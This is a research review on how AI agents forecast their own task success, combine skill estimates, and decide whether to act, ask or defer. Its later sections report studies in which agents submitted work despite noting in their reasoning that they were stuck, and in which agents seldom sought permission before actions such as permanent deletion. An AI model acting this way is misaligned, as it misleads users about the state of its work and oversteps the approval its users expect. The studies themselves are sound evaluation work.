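Training on some combinations of skills helps only a little with others, which suggests that combining is not a single skill. In *When Skills Fail to Compose*, the researchers retrained the second skill in a pair to work after several first skills. Its accuracy reached 90.4% with those skills, but only 10.4% with a first skill left out of training, compared with 5.7% before retraining. Yu and colleagues found that training a model on chains of one length greatly reduced failures at that length but helped only a little with other lengths.

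Some changes help with many combinations at once. Reasoning before answering reduced the gap for several kinds of two-fact question, and a second call helped with nearly all the learned skills. There may therefore be a general ability to combine skills, but its success rate varies, so an agent could not measure it once and reuse the result.

### Estimating the factor in advance

The average accuracy of other skill pairs can be a poor estimate for a new pair. In one set of 27 pairs of learned digit skills on Qwen2.5-0.5B, accuracy in one call averaged 9%, but two pairs scored 97% and 88%, and 14 scored zero. An agent that forecast 9% for every pair would be wrong about nearly every pair that worked.

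Small changes in wording or format can also have a large effect. Greenblatt found that Gemini 3 Pro could add two numerical facts 89% of the time without written reasoning. Its accuracy was 36% when it had to name the chemical element whose atomic number was such a sum. Adding a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after ordinary two-fact questions raised its accuracy on them from 46% to 60%.

Some failures might be predictable from a model's internals. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) calculates an interference score from how a model represents the concepts it has to combine. On SCAN, a test in which models translate simple commands into sequences of actions, combinations with higher scores were more likely to fail in nearly all settings where the model still made mistakes. However, the method requires access to the model's internals, and the SCAN result does not show that it would work for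 agents' skills.

The most direct way to detect interference is to test the combination. Suppose the skills' standalone success rates imply a 90% success rate for the combination, but interference would halve this to 45%. An examiner could run ten trials and accept the combination if at least eight succeed. This rule would accept it 93% of the time if the skills don't interfere and only 3% of the time if they do. Smaller losses take more trials to detect, and reliably distinguishing 90% from 80% would take about 85.

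Testing every pair quickly becomes impractical. A library of 100 skills has 9,900 ordered pairs, so ten trials of each would take 99,000 runs without covering groups of three. It makes more sense to test the combinations that expected tasks require, in the order and format the agent will use. The replacement test suggests repeating these trials whenever one of the skills changes. Repairing a failed combination can also make a skill's old standalone results obsolete. When researchers retrained a learned skill on eight examples of a failed combination, its median standalone accuracy fell to between 1% and 23%, unless the training also included its original task.

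An agent that has tested its skills only one at a time has no direct evidence about c. Setting c to 1 is most reasonable when the agent performs each skill in a separate step and writes down the result in the form that the next skill was tested on. If it has to use several skills in one step, the product of its standalone success rates could be close to its actual success rate or far too high, and it can't find out which by running more standalone tests.

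## Forecasts assembled from parts

A model can estimate the chance that each part of a task succeeds, and researchers can calculate a forecast from those estimates rather than ask for one overall judgment. In the most detailed test described here, this greatly improved calibration but did not reliably improve the ranking of successes above failures. That test covered finished attempts. For forecasts made in advance, researchers have compared what a task demands with a profile of a model's abilities.

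### Scoring an attempt claim by claim

King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, had a language model read the record of a finished attempt and estimate the chance that it had succeeded. Their method borrows from assurance cases, the structured arguments that engineers use to show that a system is safe. In their example, an agent has to repair a function that skips the last number when it calculates an average, so that the average of 1, 2 and 3 comes out as 1.5. The method has four steps:

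1. The model starts with the claim that the agent completed its task. It splits this into claims that are each necessary and together sufficient, such as that the bug is gone and that the repair introduced no new defects. It can also restate a general claim in terms of the task, for instance that the repaired loop now covers every number exactly once.
2. It attaches events from the record to each final claim and marks whether they support it, undermine it or leave it unverified. A correct test result supports the claim about the loop. An abandoned attempt to run the project's full test suite leaves it unverified.
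3. In a separate call for each final claim, a model reads this evidence and a shortened record, then states the probability that the claim is true.
4. The forecast is the product of these probabilities.

The model is instructed to describe what must be true of the result, not how the agent achieved it, so the claims do not correspond to individual skills. One weak skill, such as reading unfamiliar code, could make both claims about the repair false, and a single claim can depend on several skills. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3 did the tasks, but a separate model, either Qwen-3.8 27B or GPT-5.6 Sol, estimated whether they had succeeded.

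### Better calibration but not better ranking

King and colleagues tested the method on 2,094 attempts at three kinds of task. These were the harder software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, office work with many tools in EnterpriseOps-Gym, and long tasks in SkillsBench, for which the agent receives written skills. They compared it with asking for a single forecast, and with asking for a single forecast while suggesting that the model break the task into claims as it reasons. With Qwen-3.8 27B as the judge, the results were:

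| | SWE-bench Verified | EnterpriseOps-Gym | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents' success rate** | 73% | 39% | 49% |
| **ECE** | | | |
| Single forecast | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Single forecast, claims in the reasoning | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Claims scored separately and multiplied | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| **AUROC** | | | |
| Single forecast | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Single forecast, claims in the reasoning | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
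| Claims scored separately and multiplied | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| **Decision utility** | | | |
| Single forecast | 0.27 | −0.57 | −0.33 |
| Single forecast, claims in the reasoning | 0.27 | −0.50 | −0.40 |
| Claims scored separately and multiplied | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Decision utility is the average score of imaginary users who each accept a result only if the forecast reaches their threshold. Accepting a correct result earns 1 point. Accepting a wrong one loses more points the higher the user's threshold, such as 9 points for a user who demands 90%. Rejecting everything scores 0. Confident mistakes lower the score much more than uncertain ones. Averaged over all thresholds, a failed attempt loses 3.6 points if its forecast was 99% but only 0.19 if it was 50%.

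Suggesting that the model break down the task in its reasoning hardly helped. On a separate set of development tasks, King and colleagues gave the model a finished graph of claims and evidence and asked for a single number. The ECE was 0.35, compared with 0.38 when the model only reasoned about claims and 0.10 when it scored them separately and the researchers multiplied the scores. Most of the improvement came from separate scoring and multiplication. But the model ranked attempts best when it only reasoned about claims, with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the full method.

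The method also ranked attempts poorly when Claude Opus 4.7 did the software repairs in Claude Code. Its AUROC was 0.54, while single forecasts reached 0.64 to 0.67.

A constant forecast equal to the agent's overall success rate on the benchmark would have had a decision utility of about 0.38, 0.09 and 0.15, slightly higher than the full method's scores. Its Brier scores would have been 0.20, 0.24 and 0.25, compared with 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 for the full method. But a constant forecast can't help anyone choose between attempts, and unlike the full method, it requires a record of past results.

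When such a record exists, correcting single forecasts works almost as well. King and colleagues rescaled these forecasts with one number fitted to the development tasks, and the forecasts' decision utility rose to 0.34, 0.07 and 0.15. Scoring claims separately is therefore most useful for a new agent or a new kind of task with no track record. Separate scoring cost 4 to 7 cents per attempt, less than the attempt did.

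### The same scores, combined in different ways

King and colleagues also combined the same claim scores with different rules, using attempts at other EnterpriseOps-Gym tasks and at artificial software repairs from SWE-smith. Because the claims and scores did not change, any difference between the results comes from the rule:

| Rule | Office tasks: ECE | Office tasks: AUROC | Software repairs: ECE | Software repairs: AUROC |
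|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Geometric mean | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Lowest score | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Lowest chance the scores allow | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

Multiplying the scores gave the best calibration of these rules on both sets. Averaging did badly because high scores on most claims offset a low score on an essential one. This is the clearest evidence so far for treating success as requiring every condition to be met, at least when the goal is calibration.

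The ranking results are less favorable to the product. The geometric mean of n scores is the nth root of their product, so both rules put attempts with the same number of claims in the same order. The gap between 0.72 and 0.67 on office tasks must therefore come from comparing attempts with different numbers of claims. Each extra claim lowers the product, even if the model only split one task more finely than another. There were only 192 office attempts, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

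Because the scores are multiplied, a single score that is too low can also make the whole forecast too low. In one office task, the agent entered a status that the system rejected, then corrected it and completed the task. The list of evidence included the rejected entry but not the correction. The model gave the claim that the agent had followed policy a 10% chance of being true, and the overall forecast fell to 8%.

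Forecasts can be well calibrated even when the claims and scores behind them are unsound. Multiplication assumes that the claims together mean the same as the original task, so King and colleagues had three models check samples of the graphs. Qwen-3.8 27B's restatements kept a claim's meaning in only 14% to 59% of cases, depending on the benchmark and the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol did better, at 37% to 75%, but its forecasts were worse calibrated. On the office tasks in the main test, its assembled forecasts averaged 15%, although 39% of the attempts succeeded. When asked for a single forecast instead, it predicted that almost every attempt would succeed. Qwen-3.8 27B's assembled forecasts averaged 39%, the same as the success rate, perhaps because errors in its claims and scores canceled out.

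### Scoring each step or the whole response

A model can also judge the steps an agent took instead of the conditions for success. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (Mavi, Jaroria and Sun, 2025) compared step-by-step scores with a single score for the whole response. A small Llama model solved GSM8K mathematics problems with a calculator and answered chains of questions about a text in CoQA, a conversation benchmark. The solutions averaged about 5 steps and the conversations about 13.

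Mavi and colleagues flagged a response if any step looked wrong, which amounts to using the lowest confidence among the steps. (Their formula takes the minimum of the error probabilities, which would flag a response only if every step looked wrong, but this appears to be a slip.) The AUROC for detecting faulty responses was:

| Source of the score | GSM8K, whole | GSM8K, by step | CoQA, whole | CoQA, by step |
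|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's stated confidence | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.624 |
| Llama-3.2-11B as judge | 0.586 | 0.676 | 0.522 | 0.613 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |
| A model trained to score answers | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.952 |
| Probabilities of the words written | 0.649 | 0.395 | 0.523 | 0.849 |
| Internal activations | 0.608 | 0.750 | 0.792 | 0.919 |

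Scoring by step worked better for every method on CoQA, where one wrong answer makes the whole conversation count as wrong. The agent answered 81% of the questions correctly but got only 16% of the conversations entirely right. On mathematics, scoring by step helped three of the six methods and hurt the rest. The agent's stated confidence was close to useless on mathematics, with or without scoring by step.

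Scoring by step is also less suitable when an agent can succeed despite a mistake. In 60 of 879 mathematics solutions, the agent reached the right answer despite a faulty step. When Mavi and colleagues judged solutions only by the final answer, step scores became slightly less accurate and whole-response scores improved.

The lowest step score is useful for ranking responses, but it isn't the probability that all the steps are correct. The trained scorers' outputs were closer to the conditional probabilities that the chain rule multiplies, because their training included corrected versions of all the earlier steps.

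### Do estimates of the parts agree with the whole?

Someone who asks a model for both a single forecast and estimates of the parts may find that they contradict each other. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models for such contradictions. The models estimated probabilities for 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England, as well as for combinations of the two. The answers should satisfy equations such as these:

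P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B)

P(A) + P(B but not A) = P(A or B)

The models came close to satisfying equations with the same number of estimates on each side. When one side had more estimates, its total was usually too high, a kind of error people also make. The error grew with the number of extra estimates.

Zhu and Griffiths explain this pattern by supposing that every stated probability is pulled toward 50%. For example, a model might state 0.8 times the probability it believes, plus 0.1. The added amounts then cancel in the equation with two estimates on each side, but an extra 0.1 remains on the left of the other equation.

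When an agent's stated probabilities are pulled toward 50%, a forecast assembled from parts can be much worse than a single forecast for the whole task. For example, an agent might correctly believe that it has a 90% chance at each of five independent skills, and therefore a 59% chance at a task that needs them all, but state 82% for each skill and 57% for the whole task. The single forecast is nearly right, but the product of the five skill estimates is only 37%.

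The models date from 2023, and the questions were about weather and politics, not the models' own success. The larger models were also more consistent. But the test would be easy to repeat with current agents. If an agent gives itself a higher chance of completing a task than of performing one of the skills the task requires, its estimates are inconsistent and at least one of them is wrong.

### Comparing demands with abilities

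A forecast made before an attempt can rely only on the task and on what the agent has done before. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe both on the same scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Their system, ADeLe, has 18 scales for what a question demands. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes. A separate number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

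Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. For instance, finding the only blue car in a lot full of red ones is level 1 for attention. GPT-4o used written descriptions of the levels to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. To measure knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues group questions by their level on the natural science scale, leave out any question with a higher level on another scale, and fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates. Llama-3.1-405B's ability was 4.3. Unlike ability in item response theory, this number does not depend on which other models were tested.

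However, an estimate of one skill can also reflect others. For example, a question at level 4 for natural science can also require level 4 reasoning. If the model fails because of its reasoning, the failure still lowers its estimated knowledge of science.

The main predictor does not use these ability profiles. For each language model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict success from the demand ratings. The forest has no fixed rule for combining demands. It learns from the model's record which combinations tend to lead to failure. They compared it with logistic regression, which adds the demands up, and with a forest that knew only how unusual, long and guessable each question was. The average AUROC for 15 language models was:

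| Predictor | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, all demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression, all demands | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Random forest, three features only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The full forest was also well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01 on familiar tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks. Its lead over logistic regression suggests that the effects of different demands do not simply add together. But a forest can learn that the effect of a single demand varies with its level, so the gap does not show that every ability is essential. The three-feature results show that much of the accuracy comes from features largely unrelated to particular skills.

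Zhou and colleagues also tried a formula that needs no training. It subtracts each demand from the matching ability, uses the logistic function to turn each difference into a probability, and combines the probabilities. The ordinary average had an AUROC of 0.741, the geometric mean 0.738, and a rule between the two 0.757. All three were much worse calibrated than the forest.

None of these averages treats every ability as essential. Zhou and colleagues illustrate their approach with a system that has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure because the second ability is too low. Their formulas, leaving out the term for guessing, predict something else:

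| How the four probabilities combine | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.67 |
| Rule between the average and the geometric mean | 0.57 |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 |
| Minimum | 0.12 |
| Product | 0.07 |

With 18 scales, abilities that the question hardly requires would hide the weakness even more. But multiplying the estimates could count the same weakness repeatedly, because failures caused by one weak ability can lower the estimates of several others.

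Success can also depend on tendencies that aren't abilities. An agent may do badly at a task because it is too willing to take risks or too cautious. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, model this by multiplying the chance that an agent has enough of a tendency by the chance that it doesn't have too much. They made better predictions using both abilities and tendencies than using either alone.

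ADeLe's tests used short text questions and models no newer than o1 and the small DeepSeek-R1 models. An agent could still use the approach to forecast its own success by rating a new task's demands and comparing them with its past results.

### Suitability for workplace tasks

Rating the demands of every task at a workplace would take too long. For *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, the researchers therefore asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most for their main activities. Each employee chose five abilities per activity and divided 100 points among them. These points became the weights w in a suitability score:

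S = (w1·θ1^p + w2·θ2^p + …)^(1/p)

Here θ is an AI system's level on each ability, and p is an adjustable number. At p = 1 the score is an average, and lowering p moves it toward the system's lowest ability. The researchers used p = 0, which gives a weighted geometric mean.

The score is useful for comparing systems, but it isn't a probability of success. It weights each ability by its importance to the task, not by how much of it the task requires. On the study's logarithmic scale, the six AI systems averaged 5.59 for factual memory but only 0.29 for keeping track of objects. If an activity's weights were 90 points for memory and 10 for object tracking, the average system would score 5.06. That high score would be misleading if the work is impossible without good object tracking.

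The researchers had used a different rule to estimate the abilities. They assumed that success on a test question depends mostly on the ability that falls furthest short of its demand. Suppose a question demands level 3 of both memory and object tracking. The average system exceeds the memory demand by 2.59 and falls short of the object-tracking demand by 2.71. These differences average −0.06, but the rule gives −2.0, much closer to the object-tracking shortfall. If we ignore a constant that applies to all questions, the chance of success is 49% using the average and 12% using the rule.

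They chose this rule after testing it on 20 simulated agents. The correlation between true and estimated abilities averaged 0.84, compared with 0.79 for a rule that averages the differences. But the researchers generated each set of simulated answers with the same rule they then used to analyze it. As they acknowledge, the test can't show whether weaknesses limit real systems in this way.

### Choosing subgoals that are likely to succeed

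An agent can use estimates for single skills without turning them into a forecast. In Carta, Gaven and colleagues' *HERAKLES* (2025), a language model plans how to reach goals in Crafter, a survival game, and a smaller network carries out the actions. A separate estimator learns from experience which subgoals the smaller network can reliably achieve. The language model may choose only from these subgoals, and it gets a new list each time it chooses.

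When the two networks reach a difficult goal together, the smaller one also trains on the whole sequence of actions. Once it can reach the goal reliably by itself, that goal becomes a single option for the planner. A task that needed five steps at first may later need only one, so the skills a forecast should include can change as an agent learns.

A long plan can still be unreliable when each of its subgoals is reliable, because the small risks add up. The planner can respond to a failure by choosing another subgoal, but an agent deciding whether to start a task would still need an estimate for the whole plan.

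### Testing assembled forecasts before a task

None of these studies has an agent estimate its chance of success at each skill before a task and then combine the estimates into a forecast. To test this, researchers could write a fixed list of skills for each task, so that the number of parts doesn't depend on how finely the agent divides it. They would measure the agent's standalone success rate at each skill without showing it the results. Separate copies of the agent would then give either a single forecast for the whole task or an estimate for each skill, and another copy would attempt the task.

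The results could show where an error comes from. For tasks that need three skills, they might look like this:

| | Value |
|---|---|
| Single forecast | 0.80 |
| Product of the agent's estimates, 90% for each skill | 0.73 |
| Product of its standalone success rates, 80% for each skill | 0.51 |
| Actual success rate | 0.40 |

The drop from 0.73 to 0.51 occurs because the agent overrates its skills. The further drop to 0.40 means that the skills work less well together than the standalone tests suggest. The single forecast is only slightly higher than the product of the agent's own estimates, so a better rule for combining those estimates would remove little of the error.

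Some copies should also estimate their chance of succeeding at each skill, assuming all the earlier parts have gone well. If those estimates are accurate, their product accounts for both dependence and interference. The comparison should include a constant forecast and single forecasts rescaled with past results, because otherwise a product could score better just by being lower.

Ranking would be the harder test to pass. With 400 tasks, half of them successful, an AUROC of 0.65 has a margin of error of about 0.05. An experiment with 100 tasks, like the one by Kaddour and colleagues, would probably be too small to detect a modest improvement.

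## Deciding when to act and when to hand over

An agent that has forecast its chance of success still has to decide whether to attempt the task or hand it over. The decision depends on how much success is worth, how much damage a failure would do, and how well someone else would do the task.

### The threshold for acting

Suppose that success brings a gain G, failure brings a loss L, and handing the task over is worth V on average. An agent whose chance of success is p can expect pG − (1 − p)L from an attempt. This is more than V when

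p > (V + L) / (G + L)

Take the agent that succeeds at skill A 90% of the time and at skill B 60% of the time. If G and L are both 1, its decision depends on V and on how it combines the two rates:

| Rule | Forecast | V = 0.1, threshold 0.55 | V = 0.3, threshold 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.75 | attempt | attempt |
| Minimum | 0.60 | attempt | hand over |
| Product | 0.54 | hand over | hand over |

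If the true chance is 0.54, an attempt is worth 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08. When V is 0.3, an agent that uses the average attempts the task and loses 0.22 compared with handing it over. When V is 0.1, an agent that uses the minimum also wrongly attempts the task, but loses only 0.02. The loss from a wrong decision is (G + L) times the distance between the true chance and the threshold, so it is small when the two are close.

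The choice of rule matters only when the threshold lies between the rules' forecasts. If the loss from failure were nine times the gain from success and V were 0, the threshold would be 0.90, and the agent should hand over the task under all three rules. The rules lead to different decisions more often as tasks get longer. With ten skills at 95% each, the average and the minimum are both 0.95 but the product is 0.60, so the decision depends on the rule for any threshold between 0.60 and 0.95.

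Sometimes the agent can decide without a rule. Its two success rates alone put its chance of succeeding at both skills between 0.50 and 0.60. When V is 0.3, it should hand over the task regardless of how often its failures coincide. That overlap affects the decision only when V is between 0 and 0.2. Interference could lower the true chance below 0.50, which would strengthen the case for handing over. Retries could raise it above 0.60, so the argument assumes one try at each skill.

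### From rejection to deferral

The idea of a threshold for acting goes back to Chow's 1970 rejection rule. As Lin and colleagues present it, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a correct one, and a fixed amount λ, less than one half, for declining to answer. The best policy is to answer when the probability of being right is at least 1 − λ. The formula above gives the same threshold when G = 0, L = 1 and V = −λ.

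A fixed penalty for passing on a case doesn't account for what happens to it afterwards. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) point out that somebody usually has to decide the case, and that this person can also be wrong. They proposed learning to defer, in which a model learns when to answer and when to pass so that it and the human together do as well as possible. Chow's rule is the special case in which the human does equally well on every case. In their example, a model that is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment should still answer, despite its uncertainty, if the doctor is even worse at detecting them.

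The helper's success rate enters the threshold through V. A helper who succeeds with probability h and costs k gives V = hG − (1 − h)L − k, and the rule becomes

p > h − k / (G + L)

With G = L = 1, a helper who succeeds 95% of the time and costs 0.6 gives the V of 0.3 used above. A helper who succeeds 60% of the time and costs 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.50. An agent with a 54% chance of success should then attempt the task itself, even though the helper is more likely to succeed.

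The agent therefore needs to forecast the helper's success as well as its own. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to use samples of an expert's past decisions to learn when to defer. Their method is consistent, meaning that with enough data it finds the best combination of predictor and deferral rule. Past decisions can become out of date, so *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) replaces the expert's fixed error rate with one that changes over time. The helper's success also depends on what information the agent passes along. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) chooses the expert and the extra information together, because the same information may correct one expert's mistake but add little to another's prediction.

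On a long task, V can change while the agent works. Lin and colleagues note that deferral is most valuable before the agent does something it can't undo, and that two runs with the same risk of failure may need different responses. Suppose an agent's chance of success has fallen to 40% in two runs. In the first, it has changed nothing, a helper can start afresh, and V is 0.3. The threshold is then 65%, so the agent should hand over. In the second, it has already deleted the original data and V is −0.8. The threshold is then 10%, so the agent should continue. A warning that comes before such damage can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one that comes after it.

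### Whether models act on their forecasts

A good threshold is useful only if the agent applies it. Barkan and colleagues tested whether models do so by offering them contracts for short Python tasks. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one lost $1, and declining cost nothing. To maximize average profit, a model should therefore have accepted any contract it had more than a 50% chance of solving. Each model received 512 sequences of nine contracts and was told after each one it accepted whether it had succeeded.

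On average, the model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing, and a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts, and its profits had risen. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts and earned about nothing. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. They had become only slightly better at telling which tasks they could solve.

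Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models decided roughly rationally given their stated probabilities of success, and that overconfidence limited their profits. For each level of accumulated profit, they found the stated probability that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and these thresholds correctly predicted nearly all decisions. The thresholds were above 50%, which is a sign of risk aversion and partly made up for the overconfidence. For example, an agent that overstates every chance of success by 20 points and accepts only contracts it rates above 70% makes the same decisions as a calibrated agent that accepts those it rates above 50%.

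The evidence for rationality has limits. Each model gave its probability and its decision in the same reply, which makes it easy for the two to agree. Barkan and colleagues also calculated from the thresholds how much each model valued money, and they cite as further support that larger amounts were always valued more. But their calculation gives this result for any thresholds between 0% and 100%.

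Models did much worse in a test with higher stakes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a correct answer earned 1 point, a refusal earned 0 and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. A model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least 91% when the penalty is 10, or 99% when it is 100. The models kept answering almost every question. On HLE, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67% when the penalty was 10 or more, and only 26% of its decisions were consistent with its stated confidence.

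The researchers then applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence themselves, instead of leaving the decision to the model. This improved the scores of all ten models on HLE, but every score stayed below zero, the score for refusing every question. The models were so overconfident that they lost points even when their forecasts were used correctly.

These results may be compatible with those of Barkan and colleagues. When the penalty equals the reward, the confidence threshold for acting is only 50%, and with penalties up to 5, most decisions in the second test also matched the models' stated confidence. The contracts also presented accepting and declining as equal options, whereas a model given an exam question may be strongly inclined to answer it.

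Another explanation is that deciding whether to answer itself combines several skills. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) identifies three: answering the question, estimating the chance of being right, and weighing the possible gains and losses. In one test of six models from 2024, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. The models refused only 6% to 42% of the time on science questions from GPQA. When the researchers replaced the question with a plain gamble that had the same scoring, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time.

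When wrong answers were penalized heavily, models scored better with a separate call for each skill. With 1 point for a correct answer and a loss of 8 for a wrong one, they averaged −3.47 points per GPQA question with a single prompt that explained the stakes, −3.43 with a prompt that took them through the three skills in order, and −1.31 with separate calls. The gain resembles the advantage of two calls over one when models combine learned skills. Refusing every question would still have scored higher, at 0, and separate calls slightly reduced scores when the stakes were low.

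### When the agent lacks information

So far, a low forecast has meant that the agent should hand the task over. But an agent may have the necessary skills and lack a fact that only the user knows. Suppose that G and L are 1, that asking a question costs 0.2, and that an agent's current chance of success is 30%:

| Reason for the low forecast | Attempt now | Ask, then attempt | Hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
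| The agent lacks a skill | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| The agent lacks a fact that would raise its chance to 90% | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Both rows have the same forecast but different best responses, so a single probability isn't enough to choose between asking and handing over. *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, a 2026 study of online deferral, supports consulting an expert only if the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. The agent in the first row doesn't meet this condition because no answer would make it more skilled.

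In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice when they need to ask. They took 300 software and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each. One database question asks about "quick" pit stops without defining how short a stop must be. Other tasks contain instructions that contradict each other. The agent could question a simulated human, who answered only questions about these gaps.

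With all the information, models completed 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask, they completed 4% to 24%. The results for each kind of task were:

| | Success with full information | Success when free to ask | Gaps resolved by asking | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Databases** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
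| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| **Software** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

To succeed at a task, the agent has to resolve every gap. An agent that resolves each gap 61% of the time, independently, resolves all four gaps in a task only 14% of the time. Asking more questions isn't a complete solution, because each one takes somebody's time.

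The models failed in different ways. The GPT models worked from wrong assumptions and seldom noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

Many gaps also became visible only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database but only 11% when it had just the task description. An agent that forecasts from the description alone will therefore miss most of these gaps, however well it knows its own skills.

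Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models could almost never complete without asking, so these figures don't show how often agents fail for lack of information in ordinary work. They also trained Qwen3 32B by rewarding relevant questions and penalizing irrelevant ones, and both its questions and its success rate improved. Training on database tasks also helped on software tasks, and vice versa, although each test set had only 30 tasks.

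### When the agent lacks permission

An agent may also need approval even when it has all the skills and information a task requires. Suppose a user asks it to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the trash is reasonable, but deleting it permanently may not be, even though the agent is sure to succeed at both.

A threshold on the chance of success accounts for the need for permission only if it includes the harm of acting without it. If that harm is U whether or not the action succeeds, the threshold becomes (V + L + U) / (G + L), where V is now the value of asking first. With G = L = 1 and V = 0.3, any U above 0.7 raises the threshold above 1, so the agent should ask first however confident it is.

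*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) distinguishes between acting, asking for permission, requesting a missing fact and refusing. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios, such as the one about the thumbnail. Ten models first judged proposed actions. They then received 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools and could ask the user at any point.

Every model asked less often when it carried out the task than when it judged the proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of its tasks with a question. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures were 40.0% and 6.7%. Pochampally can't tell what caused the drop because the two settings differed in several ways. In the tasks, for example, the models didn't see the proposed action, and the instructions never mentioned permission. Still, a model's answers about hypothetical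 actions are a poor guide to how often it will check with its user.

Wording the same question in five equivalent formats also changed how often one model chose to act, by up to 52.5 percentage points. When a written policy determined whether to act, the three models Pochampally tested followed it with 97% to 100% accuracy. A user who knows in advance which actions need approval can therefore avoid much of this inconsistency by listing them.

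Whether a model acts also depends on whether the user's reply answers its question. When a model simply asked for permission and the user replied "Yes, go ahead with that action", it acted 97.5% of the time. When it asked about timing, the same reply led it to act only a third of the time, because the reply didn't specify when to act.

### When one person helps many agents

The value of asking or handing over also depends on how busy the helper is. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one human helper. Each agent lacks one fact. It can search for the fact in old records, ask the helper, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The helper is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time.

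In one example, the records have a 60% chance of containing the fact, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search therefore has a 30% chance of success. After two failures, the chance for the next search is 14%, because the records now seem less likely to contain the fact. The agent should search a limited number of times before asking a person, and the limit should be higher when interrupting that person is worse. It should ask immediately if an interruption is 1.5 times as bad as one period of delay, and after three failed searches if it is eight times as bad. It should also keep searching for a while after asking and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

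An agent with other work to do may need to ask a person sooner. It can ask and keep working while it waits for the answer, whereas searching would delay that work. An agent with nothing else to do loses little by searching first. In another example, one unit of other work raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, even though the agent acts optimally in both cases. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of whether it wastes people's time.

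The order in which a person should answer agents' questions depends on all the agents together. Suppose task A is urgent but a search will probably find its missing fact, while task B is less urgent and a search will probably fail. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives whose missing fact is in no record, the person should answer B first and let A's agent search, because if that search succeeds, the person will be free to help with the third task. No priority score calculated from each task alone can produce both orders.

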